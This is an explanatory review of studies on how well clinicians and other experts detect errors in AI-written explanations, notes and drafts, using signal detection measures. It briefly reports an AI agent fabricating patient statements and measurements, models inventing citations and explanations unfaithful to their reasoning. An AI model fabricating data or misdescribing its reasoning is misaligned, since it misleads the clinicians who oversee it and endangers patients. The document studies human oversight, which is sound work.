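# Can domain experts catch errors in complex AI explanations?

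## What it means to check an AI explanation, and how success is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now give doctors, programmers and other specialists explanations with their answers. An AI explanation here means any reasons, evidence or account of method given with an answer, from one sentence to a long report. Most of the explanations that researchers have studied come from large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that generate text, and most of the research is medical. Typically the specialist reads the explanation and then accepts, changes or rejects the answer. The US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes this as a shift in the clinician's role from decision-maker to AI reviewer, and cautions that people do not always review effectively or consistently. How often a study finds that they do depends on what it counts as success.

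A radiology case shows what checking an AI explanation involves. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4 20 cases and asked for a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons. In one case, a 59-year-old woman came to an emergency department with four days of pain and inflammation in her right eye, which had been blind for several years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket, many masses in the liver, swollen lymph nodes and diseased bone in the spine. Surgeons removed the eye, partly for relief and partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis. In a reply of about 200 words, GPT-4 correctly diagnosed metastatic ocular melanoma, a cancer that starts in the eye and spreads, and supported the diagnosis with six labeled steps. One of those steps contains no evidence for the diagnosis. Under "Pathological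 Confirmation", GPT-4 wrote only that surgeons had removed the eye to get tissue, but the case includes no laboratory result, so pathology had confirmed nothing. A radiologist who reads only the label will think the diagnosis is better supported than it is.

### The material under review

The woman's case is a vignette, a short written patient case that researchers use in place of a real patient. GPT-4's reply is a chain-of-thought explanation, in which the model writes out step-by-step reasoning that leads to its answer. A reviewer's task depends on the explanation's format. When Spitzer and colleagues asked for a ranked list of possible diagnoses for the same patient, GPT-4 put metastatic carcinoma first and gave four alternatives, none of them melanoma, with a sentence or two on each. When they asked simply for a diagnosis, it gave a three-sentence rationale that named the eye as the likely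 origin of the cancer. Checking the list means thinking of a diagnosis it doesn't suggest, which is a different task from spotting an empty step in the chain-of-thought explanation's otherwise sound argument.

Systems that read images often give a heat map instead of verbal reasons, coloring the regions of the scan that supposedly drove the result. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a plausible heat map is weak evidence because it does not establish that the system reasoned that way.

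Clinicians use machine-written summaries of patient records as evidence, even though the summaries don't argue for a conclusion. Their typical errors are omissions and hallucinations, which are statements by a model that are false or that its source material does not support. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences of machine-written notes. The hallucination rate was 1.47% and the omission rate was 3.45%. Such counts depend on how the errors are defined. A medical definition quoted in *Development and Evaluation of a Hallucination Awareness Scale for Healthcare Professionals* covers only errors that could alter a clinical decision, and the annotators put 44% of the hallucinations in roughly that class.

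AI agents, which carry out a series of actions on their own, also report what they did. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* describes tests of one agent, OpenManus, on simulated consultations. OpenManus fabricated 728 patient statements and measurements, an average of 3.4 per scenario, and a filter then blocked most of them. Without a log of the consultation, someone reading the final report has nothing to check an invented blood pressure against.

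### Three separate checks

In the newsletter article *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, emergency physician Ashoo (2026) divides verification into checks of sources, interpretation and the conclusion.

The source check establishes whether the cited references exist and contain what the answer attributes to them. This is the easy part because a reader can look up a citation, but it is still necessary. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* found that more than one in four model-generated citations in neurocritical care matched no real publication. Many of the invented citations had believable authors, a known journal and a volume number, and only a database search could expose them.

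Checking interpretation takes longer because the reviewer has to know the evidence well enough to see that the model overstated a finding, ignored a conflicting study or applied a trial's results to patients the trial excluded. The reviewer must then judge whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence together and suits this patient. A recommendation can be wrong even when every reference is genuine and every sentence is defensible. *When fluency outpaces provenance* draws similar distinctions for health information and observes that an ordinary list of citations often shows only that the sources exist, and sometimes not even that reliably.

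These checks differ mainly in how much time and effort it takes to establish whether an AI output is correct. Ashoo points out that a physician who reads the studies, weighs them and works out a conclusion has done most of the work that the AI was supposed to save.

A correct answer also doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. *Performance of Plug-In Augmented ChatGPT and Its Ability to Quantify Uncertainty* reduces a model's response to the form "answer A because of information B", which lets researchers distinguish false information from a faulty link between true information and the answer. In *Performance of ChatGPT-4 on Taiwanese Traditional Chinese Medicine Licensing Examinations*, a human reviewer found wrong explanations for 69 of 209 right answers and right explanations for 46 of 267 wrong ones. A reader who verified each statement in those 46 explanations would have found nothing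 false and could still have accepted a wrong answer. In the eye case, by contrast, the "confirmation" step fails the source check against the patient's record, but the other steps still support the conclusion.

A specialist can check whether the reasons in an explanation are true and sufficient to support the conclusion, but this doesn't show whether the model relied on them. Ashoo stresses that the explanation is itself model output and may not accurately describe the process that produced the conclusion. Spitzer and colleagues also cite evidence that explanations can be unfaithful to a model's decision. A good rationale for one answer therefore gives only limited assurance about the same system's next answer.

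### How review goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two forms. In a commission error, the clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because the AI gave no prompt. A radiologist who never considers melanoma because it isn't on the ranked list has made an omission error, which even careful checking of the five listed diagnoses would not have prevented. AHRQ describes a related problem called automation complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly, especially one that rarely fails.

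Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, which researchers can count. Automation bias can cause it, but so can a lack of knowledge, as when a doctor checks the advice diligently but doesn't know enough to spot the error. An override is a reviewer's decision to reject or change the AI's answer, and it may be right or wrong.

Some failures have more to do with mental capacity than with trust. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold and use at once. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, puts that amount at about four chunks. Experts can fit more into a chunk, for example by seeing a familiar cluster of symptoms as one thing, but six steps of argument and the facts of a case can still exceed the limit. This is one reason longer material is harder to check. Some designers respond with cognitive forcing,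 interface rules that make users think before accepting AI advice, for example by requiring them to record their own answer first.

### Measuring detection

To measure how well people catch errors, researchers need to know where the errors are. Many studies therefore use planted errors, which are mistakes that researchers insert into an AI output or knowingly leave in it. The detection rate is the share of actual errors that a reviewer notices, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. The two rates need to be read together because a reviewer who flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

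Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, combines them. Suppose that each explanation gives a reviewer some impression of wrongness, faint or strong. Flawed explanations give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, because some errors look innocent and some correct statements look odd. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to recover two quantities from the reviewer's answers:

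d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the detection rate, called the "hit rate" in this literature, and F is the false alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) explains sensitivity, d′, as how different good and bad work look, and the criterion, c, as where the overseer draws the line. More precisely, d′ is the distance between the average impressions that flawed and sound explanations make. When d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell them apart. The criterion is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. A reviewer with a negative c is more ready to flag explanations, and one with a positive c is more ready to let them pass.

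Take 100 explanations, 20 of them wrong, and two reviewers who read them all.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong explanations flagged (of 20) | 12 | 18 |
| Correct explanations flagged (of 80) | 8 | 40 |
| Detection rate, H | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| False alarm rate, F | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| d′ | 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53 | 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 |
| c | 0.51 | −0.64 |

B catches more errors than A but is worse at telling wrong explanations from correct ones. B catches more because B has a lower threshold for flagging an explanation. If A lowered the threshold enough to flag half of the correct explanations, as B does, A would catch about 19 of the 20 errors. Fewer than one in three of B's flags mark a real error, compared with three in five of A's.

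It does not follow that A is the better safeguard. B catches six more errors at the price of 32 more false alarms, a good exchange wherever a missed error costs more than about five times as much as a false alarm. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the general rule. A reviewer should flag an explanation when the evidence favors "wrong" over "right" by at least this ratio:

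β* = [P(correct) / P(wrong)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

P(correct) and P(wrong) are the shares of explanations that are correct and wrong. V_CR and V_H are the values of passing a correct explanation and catching an error, and C_FA and C_M are the costs of a false alarm and a miss. In the example, the first fraction is 4. If the stakes for wrong explanations are four times those for correct ones, β* is 1 and the best criterion is c = 0, which lies between A's and B's. A checker needs more evidence before flagging an explanation when errors are rarer, and less when misses do more harm. Peh and colleagues, who design tests of how well people work with AI, note that a test that scores only hits rewards candidates for being suspicious. They recommend including true but surprising statements alongside the errors and scoring whether candidates leave those statements unflagged.

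Radiologists learned the value of this distinction long before AI. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that in 1949 people were disturbed that radiologists disagreed about the same X-rays, and could not explain why. Part of the reason turned out to be that some radiologists called an image abnormal more readily than others. Instructors then told radiologists to go through all the images with a low threshold and re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed signal detection theory as a framework for human oversight of AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as signal detection, but adds that the overseer must have access to the relevant cues in time.

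Measuring accuracy alone can miss a change in how much evidence people require before they accept something. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 members of the public to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation had a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower than people without AI, meaning that they accepted a theme on weaker evidence. Word puzzles are very different from diagnosis, but the same shift could go unnoticed in any study that reports only the proportion of correct decisions.

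The measures assume that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal width particularly doubtful, and testing it requires graded ratings rather than yes-or-no answers. When a reviewer catches every error or none, z is infinite. The usual correction adds half an error to the number caught and one to the total, so 20 out of 20 becomes 20.5 out of 21. With a handful of planted errors per person, this correction can change d′ considerably.

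Papers also differ in what they call a "hit". *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) tested 137 trainee general practitioners in China on GPT-4o's answers to examination questions, half of them wrong, and reported a median hit rate of 86% with a mean d′ of only 0.39. That study counted accepting a correct answer as a hit. In terms of error detection, the trainees flagged about 26% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones. Swapping the labels leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c, but a reader who mistook the 86% for a detection rate would greatly overestimate how many errors the trainees caught.

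### Errors noticed and decisions made

In error-counting studies, participants judge an AI output and researchers record which mistakes they notice. In one that Ashoo summarizes, junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the hallucinations in GPT-4o's medical information. In decision-scoring studies, researchers grade the diagnosis or plan that participants give. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes such a trial, in which 44 physicians worked through six vignettes with optional ChatGPT advice. The advice was error-free for some physicians and contained planted errors for others, and the main outcome was a diagnostic reasoning score.

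The two measures can disagree because an error in an explanation need not affect the decision. Spitzer and colleagues found that when GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanation led to a correct diagnosis, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 90.8% of cases if the explanation was correct and 94.0% if it was flawed. Radiologists could have produced the 94.0% figure either by noticing every flaw and keeping the correct diagnosis or by skipping the explanation. Overrides are also ambiguous, because the study counts any departure from the model's diagnosis as one, including a switch from one wrong diagnosis to another.

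The quality of a decision can also depend on things other than whether someone noticed an error. About 70% of the physicians in the ChatGPT trial consulted the advice. The rest had no chance to catch its errors or be misled by them, but their scores still count in the comparison. Poor use of correct advice also lowers scores, and counting missed errors would not show this. Sánchez cites a randomized trial in which physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

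Counting the errors that participants find may overstate how many errors doctors catch in everyday practice, because a participant who knows that the task is to find mistakes will probably read more suspiciously than a doctor in the middle of a shift. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and looking for changes from right to wrong. This isolates the harm done by bad advice much better than a final score does, but it doesn't show which sentence, if any, the clinician doubted. Researchers have to ask to find that out, and their question alerts the clinician that something may be wrong.

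## How often specialists notice errors in machine-written text

In four studies of medical text from language models, clinicians noticed, fixed or declined to act on between 16% and 43% of the errors. Two doctors whom researchers asked to search clinical notes for mistakes did far better, flagging about 71% and 81% of the notes that contained one. Part of this gap comes from differences in the errors and the readers, and part from what the researchers counted as a success.

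### Clinicians reading AI output

The lowest rate comes from a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in September 2026. Junior clinicians read medical information from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, in simulated patient encounters. According to Ashoo, they detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. Detection did not improve as the clinical stakes rose, so there is no sign that the clinicians focused their attention where a mistake could do the most harm.

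Chance alone could explain the 13% of participants who noticed no hallucinations. Someone with a 0.158 probability of noticing each hallucination will miss 12 in a row about 13% of the time (0.842^12 ≈ 0.13), so if each participant saw about a dozen, we would expect about that many to notice none. Only a considerably larger share would suggest that a group of clinicians notices less than their peers. Ashoo doesn't report how many hallucinations each clinician saw, whether the researchers warned them, or how many correct statements they flagged. Ashoo also cautions against applying the result to experienced doctors.

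Practicing doctors also missed most errors in a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The researchers checked whether each doctor's edits removed the error before the doctor "sent" the reply. On average the doctors missed 66.6% of the flawed drafts, and only one doctor addressed all four. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) adds that the doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the objective errors and a similar share of the omissions.

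Biro's team measured corrections, so a doctor who felt uneasy about a draft but left it alone counts as having missed the error. An edit is also poor evidence that a doctor checked the draft for errors. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to address the errors adequately. If those ranges describe the four drafts, roughly a third to a half of the doctors who let an error through had changed something else in the same draft. A hospital that treated edits as proof of review would wrongly conclude that many of these doctors had read carefully. In the study's survey, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 70% that they were accurate.

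The general practice trainees in *Integrating AI into clinical education* had the more direct task of marking GPT-4o's responses as correct, incorrect or uncertain. GPT-4o had answered 386 questions from a Chinese medical examination, and senior doctors had identified 74 wrong answers, plus 13 right answers with faulty explanations. The trainees, whose average age was 26, judged a set of responses, half of them wrong. They worked in groups at each center so that they could not look anything up. Their detection rate was 26% and their false alarm rate 14%, as noted above, and their overall accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. They did worst on the questions about clinical cases, which GPT-4o also got wrong most often.

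The 26% is less exact than it looks, for two reasons. The trainees had three options, but the published rates divide all the judgments into two classes, and the paper does not explain how the "uncertain" answers were counted. In a clinic, a doctor who was uncertain would look something up, so it matters whether the researchers counted those answers as missed errors. The researchers also discarded five questionnaires "with all correct answers", which could mean that those trainees judged every response correctly or that they marked every response as correct, so the study may have left out either its best reviewers or its worst.

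*ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in which 20 emergency physicians and trauma surgeons at four German hospitals each read four abstracts written by GPT-5. Two abstracts made accurate claims, and two made false claims with plausible explanations. Across 40 readings of each kind, the doctors intended to act on the true abstracts 31 times and on the false ones 23 times. If declining to act counts as flagging an error, the detection rate is 43% and the false alarm rate is 23%.

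Yesil concludes that the doctors accepted false abstracts almost as often as true ones. The difference of 20 percentage points is not trivial, but 80 ratings are too few to establish it. Doctors were 1.35 times as likely to act on a true abstract as on a false one, and the 95% confidence interval for this likelihood ratio was 0.98 to 1.85. A ratio of 1 would mean that a doctor's willingness to act is no evidence that an abstract is true. The doctors also rated the true and false abstracts similarly for accuracy, at 3.15 and 2.88.

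The doctors also declined to act on nearly a quarter of the true abstracts, so some of their refusals probably had nothing to do with spotting an error. If they turned down false abstracts for unrelated reasons just as often, they refused only about 26% of the remaining false abstracts because the claim looked wrong, compared with 43% of all false abstracts refused for any reason. The ChatGPT trial that NEJM Clinician describes scored decisions, so it has no comparable figure.

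### Doctors who searched for errors

The best results come from *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 3,848 clinical texts for testing whether software can find medical errors. Each text contains one error or none. Most are medical board exam cases into which annotators wrote either the right answer or a wrong one. The other 488 are real notes from three University of Washington hospital systems, and medical students put an error into half of them. The errors concern diagnosis, management, treatment, drugs or the organism behind an infection. Because people chose the errors and much of the text began as human writing, MEDEC tests how well doctors find errors when they look for them, rather than how well they check an AI's reasoning.

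Two doctors reviewed 569 of the 925 test texts. They judged whether each text contained an error and, if so, identified the sentence and wrote a correction. In one text, a 23-year-old man who collapses while pitching in a baseball game is diagnosed with aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The examination findings point instead to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, and both doctors corrected the diagnosis.

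Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025) report in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* that one doctor was right about whether a text contained an error 79.6% of the time, and a second doctor was right 71.6% of the time. The two agreed on 69.0% of the 242 texts that both of them read. If their accuracy on those texts was typical, then each doctor was right about more than half of the texts that the other misjudged, so many of the errors they missed were ones that a doctor could see.

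Accuracy combines detection with false alarms, and neither paper gives the doctors' false alarm rates. The published figures are enough to estimate them:

accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

Here p is the share of texts with an error, 0.513 in the full test set, and H and F are the detection and false alarm rates, as before. H is about 0.81 for Doctor 1 and 0.71 for Doctor 2 when each doctor's detection rates for the five types of error are weighted by the number of test texts of each type. F is then about 0.22 for Doctor 1 and 0.28 for Doctor 2. This assumes that the texts the doctors read had the same mix of errors as the full set. For the language model GPT-4.1, which Ahmed and colleagues ran on the full set, the same calculation gives a false alarm rate of 0.21, which matches their published rate.

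A doctor can also flag a flawed text without finding the error. One case describes a 50-year-old woman with fatigue, heartburn and a low blood count, and the planted error is a stool test in place of a referral for endoscopy. Doctor 2 passed the text as correct. Doctor 1 objected, but to the lack of follow-up after a cervical biopsy. By the same weighting, each doctor identified the erroneous sentence in about 66% of the flawed texts. On the hospital notes, Doctor 1 judged correctly whether there was an error 76% of the time but was right about the sentence only 42% of the time. In about a third of those notes, Doctor 1 correctly reported an error but pointed to the wrong sentence.

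Ahmed and colleagues compared nine models from 2024 and 2025 with the doctors. With ten similar solved cases in the prompt, GPT-5 reached an accuracy of 74.1%, between the two doctors, and GPT-4.1 reached 72.9%. GPT-5 flagged far more texts. It caught about 95% of the errors, but the formula above implies that it also flagged about 48% of the correct texts. That gives a d′ of about 1.7, the same as Doctor 1's, so on this estimate GPT-5 was no better than Doctor 1 at telling flawed texts from correct ones. It caught more errors because it flagged texts on weaker evidence.

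Even these scores may overstate how well the models detect errors. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) describes tests of 15 models on pairs of texts, one correct and one corrupted. The models located the relevant passage but gave the same verdict on both versions. A test that scores each text separately counts one of those two verdicts as correct, even though the model has not distinguished the correct text from the corrupted one.

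### Reviewers of papers by people

Peer reviewers can also miss most of the errors in papers written by people. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Over the study period, they sent each reviewer the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors inserted. The reviewers reported an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, or 29% to 33%. Training given to some reviewers during the trial had only small effects.

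Individual reviewers differed widely from the averages. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the lowest of the three averages, so finding one error or four was not unusual. Reviewers most often caught biased randomization, in which a trial assigns patients to treatments in a way that can make the groups unequal from the start. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper identified this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject the paper.

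Schroter and colleagues could count only the errors that reviewers wrote down. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more, so some reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported. This can't fully explain the low counts, because reviewers who did not reject the papers reported fewer errors than those who did.

Reviewers also miss errors that nobody planted. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomized trials. These figures are in the same range as those for AI text, but that does not mean the two kinds of text are equally hard to check. To test that, researchers would have to put the same errors into the same text and vary only who the reviewers believed had written it.

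### Why the rates differ

The table restates the results in the terms of the previous section. A dash means the sources discussed above give no figure. The false alarm rates for the MEDEC doctors are the estimates explained earlier.

| Reviewers and material | Items with errors | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior clinicians, GPT-4o information | – | 15.8% | – | – |
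| Primary care doctors, drafted replies | 4 of 18 | 33% | – | – |
| General practice trainees, exam answers | Half | 26% | 14% | 0.4 |
| Acute care doctors, abstracts (declining to act) | Half | 43% | 23% | 0.6 |
| MEDEC Doctor 1, clinical texts | About half | 81% | 22% | 1.7 |
| MEDEC Doctor 2, clinical texts | About half | 71% | 28% | 1.1 |
| *BMJ* reviewers, research papers | All, with nine major errors each | 29–33% | – | – |

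The general practice trainees and the peer reviewers both missed about 70% of the errors, even though the trainees had to judge whether each response was right and finding faults is a large part of a reviewer's job. The MEDEC doctors also knew they were looking for errors, but that alone evidently doesn't explain their success.

A warning can still make reviewers more willing to flag possible errors, and the trainees' results give a rough estimate of how much that would help. With a d′ of 0.4, trainees who flagged 25% of the right answers, about the same false-alarm rate as the MEDEC doctors, would have caught about 39% of the wrong ones, 13 percentage points more than they did. The two doctors caught 76% on average, 50 points more than the trainees. Most of the difference therefore lies in how well each group could tell right from wrong in the material it was given, which changing the threshold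 for flagging would not affect.

Seniority is one possible reason for the differences in detection rates. The junior clinicians and the trainees have the two lowest rates in the table, and the MEDEC doctors were qualified physicians. But the primary care doctors were also in practice and caught only a third of the errors. The studies also gave different tasks to participants of different seniority, so comparing their averages cannot separate the effect of seniority from that of the task.

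Whether specialists notice an error probably depends more on where the evidence is than these comparisons of job titles suggest. Ben Abacha and colleagues required every error in the hospital notes to contradict at least two other parts of the same note. The examination cases included symptoms and test results that supported the right answer. A careful reader with enough medical knowledge could find these errors without opening another document. A fabricated abstract, however, can be internally consistent, and exposing it may require the original research. The trainees could consult only the exam questions, so they had no way to check anything they didn't know.

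The *BMJ* reviewers, however, missed most of the planted errors even though the evidence was on the page. They had to find 14 errors in each full paper, whereas a MEDEC doctor could stop after finding one. Guessing also helps far more in MEDEC. Someone who flagged half the texts at random would detect about half of the flawed ones, while a peer reviewer gets credit only for describing a specific error. The peer reviewers' 29% to 33% is therefore more fairly compared with the 66% of flawed texts in which the MEDEC doctors identified the right sentence. That is still about twice as high, but the gap is smaller than the one between the headline rates.

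There is much less evidence about whether more time helps, because none of the results above compares reviewers who had more time with reviewers who had less. Journal reviewers usually have days or weeks and can consult any source they like, which suggests that time and access to sources alone do not ensure high detection rates. In the trainee study, trainees who answered faster tended to apply a stricter standard for accepting an answer. This is only a correlation, and a trainee may have answered slowly because the question was hard.

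The density of errors could matter because people expect a certain rate of them. The trainees flagged about 20% of the responses they saw, although half were wrong. GPT-4o got 19% of the whole examination wrong, so flagging 20% would have suited an ordinary sample of its answers much better than this set, in which the researchers had raised the share of wrong answers. The trainees may not have had an error rate in mind, though, and half of them were unfamiliar with AI. Density also doesn't explain the differences between studies, because the primary care doctors caught a larger share of errors than the trainees did even though a smaller share of their drafts was wrong.

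How error rates in experiments compare with those in practice depends on whether errors are counted per sentence or per document. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports an evaluation in which hallucinations and omissions each affected only a few percent of machine-written sentences. But Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, products that write up consultations.

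### Which comparisons are sound

Comparisons within a study are the safest. The same acute care doctors read true and false abstracts, and the MEDEC doctors and models judged texts from the same test set. The best comparison between studies is of the trainees and the MEDEC doctors, because both groups judged items one at a time, about half of the items were wrong, and both have false alarm rates. But two doctors are a very small sample, and the materials were different. The comparison can support the conclusion that detection depends heavily on the reader and the task, but it can't be used to estimate the effect of seniority or any other single factor.

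The primary care doctors repaired 33% of flawed drafts, and the junior clinicians identified 15.8% of hallucinations. Because these rates measure different tasks, they don't show that the doctors were better at catching errors. Without false alarm rates, we also can't tell whether the doctors' higher figure reflects better judgment or more frequent objections.

False alarms are hard to measure because text that researchers treat as correct may contain errors of its own. Fox and colleagues used a language model to compare 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. If researchers had planted a single error in one of those notes, a reviewer who flagged a different sentence might well have been right, but the researchers would have counted it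 as a false alarm. The *BMJ* papers were, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, real articles that the researchers weakened after acceptance, so a reviewer could also have found a genuine fault that was not on the researchers' list.

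## Which kinds of error get past reviewers

Reviewers can find one kind of error well and another poorly, and a single detection rate does not show the difference. In a randomized trial at a pediatric emergency department, clinicians corrected 24 of 44 errors (55%) in AI-written discharge drafts. They removed 82% of the statements the model had added without support from the record, but fixed only 27% of the abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

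### Errors in emergency discharge drafts

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a trial posted on the preprint server medRxiv in October 2026. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children who were going home from one hospital's emergency department to two groups. Staff assembled the discharge documents from standard templates for one group and reviewed drafts from a language model running on the hospital's own computers for the other. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with AI drafts. The main outcome, how closely the family's understanding at follow-up agreed with the record, hardly differed between the groups (difference −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10).

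The drafts contained 22 unsupported additions and 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. Clinicians removed 18 of the additions but caught only 6 of the wrong expansions. Because the numbers are small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about 61% to 93% for additions and from 13% to 48% for abbreviations. If the errors were independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand trials. Errors in the same draft are probably not independent, which weakens the evidence somewhat.

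Yesil's explanation is that doctors skim past expansions of abbreviations that look plausible. A clinician who has just examined a child is likely to find an invented detail unfamiliar, but a wrong expansion appears where the clinician expects a term. Suppose a doctor listens to a child's chest and writes "BS normal", meaning breath sounds, and the model expands it to "bowel sounds normal". This is an ordinary sentence in an ordinary place, so the doctor may read it as what they meant to write. A single wrong word can matter a great deal. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, which collected physicians' comments on AI summaries of patient records, describes a summary that called a patient's moderate aortic stenosis "severe".

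Yesil gives no false alarm rate for the trial, so the 82% may partly reflect a readiness to delete anything unfamiliar, including accurate statements.

The errors that remained seem to have done little harm. Assessors rated none of the discrepancies in either group's final physician-facing records as seriously consequential. However, finding none in 58 AI-assisted records is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5% of records having a serious discrepancy, and the trial did not measure longer-term health after discharge.

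### What edits do and don't measure

As in the study of drafted replies to patients, edits were a poor guide to how well clinicians had checked the drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts (83%) but left 20 of the 44 errors in place. An edit counts the same whether the clinician corrected a draft's only error, reworded the sentence next to an error or deleted something true. To measure safety, someone has to search separately for errors in the original draft and the final record, then count how many the reviewer left in. Yesil recommends that hospitals audit their systems this way.

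Some edits make a document worse. In a South Korean study reported in JUCM, an urgent care journal, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, with and without drafts from a language model. Raters gave the edited drafts 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.34 for the same drafts before editing and 4.03 for notes the physicians wrote themselves. The physicians may have cut details to save the reader time, but anyone counting edits would have credited them with improving the drafts.

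In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026), a trial at Kyoto University Hospital, eight eye doctors revised AI drafts for six simulated patients. Specialists who didn't know how each document had been written rated its overall quality from 0 to 10. Editing raised the average from 6.0 to 7.8 for discharge summaries and from 5.3 to 8.0 for referrals. These scores show that editing improved the documents but not which errors remained, since a summary can gain two points for better organization and still contain a wrong abbreviation.

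### Omissions

A reader can doubt an unsupported statement on the page, but has to remember or look up what should have been there to notice an omission.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make each kind of error. Most of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company that sells medical AI software. They used 18 combinations of prompts and processing steps to produce 450 notes from the same 25 primary care consultations. Two doctors compared each note with the transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the 12,999 sentences in the notes and omissions in 3.45% of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the rates quoted earlier. Because the transcripts had far more sentences, omissions were much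 more than twice as common as hallucinations.

The counts are much further apart, with 191 hallucinated sentences and 1,712 omitted ones, about nine times as many. The doctors classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. They classed 84 hallucinations as major, about one for every five notes, and 286 omissions, about two for every three. There may be fewer missing facts than omitted sentences, because several sentences in a conversation can convey the same fact.

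The averages also include some poor designs. In one, the model broke the transcript into short facts before writing the note, and the resulting 25 notes contained 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The 25 notes written with one of the better prompts contained one major hallucination and ten major omissions. Improving the software may therefore leave reviewers with mostly omissions to find.

These rates measure how often the models made errors, not how often people caught them. The doctors found the errors using a method few clinicians would have time for. Checking an average note for hallucinations means finding support for each of its 29 sentences, while checking for omissions means going through all 110 sentences of an average transcript and deciding which ones belonged in the note. A doctor who has just seen the patient can rely partly on memory, unlike a colleague who reads the note a month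 later.

Different kinds of error also tend to occur in different parts of a document. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) tested GPT-4, now an old model, on 100 emergency visits. Of its summaries, 42% contained a hallucination and 47% omitted relevant information. Hallucinations were most common in the plan for the patient's care, where Asgari and colleagues also found major hallucinations to be most common in the notes they examined. Omissions were concentrated in the physical examination and the history of the complaint. A reviewer who reads only the plan closely, because a mistake there seems most dangerous, would miss many of these omissions.

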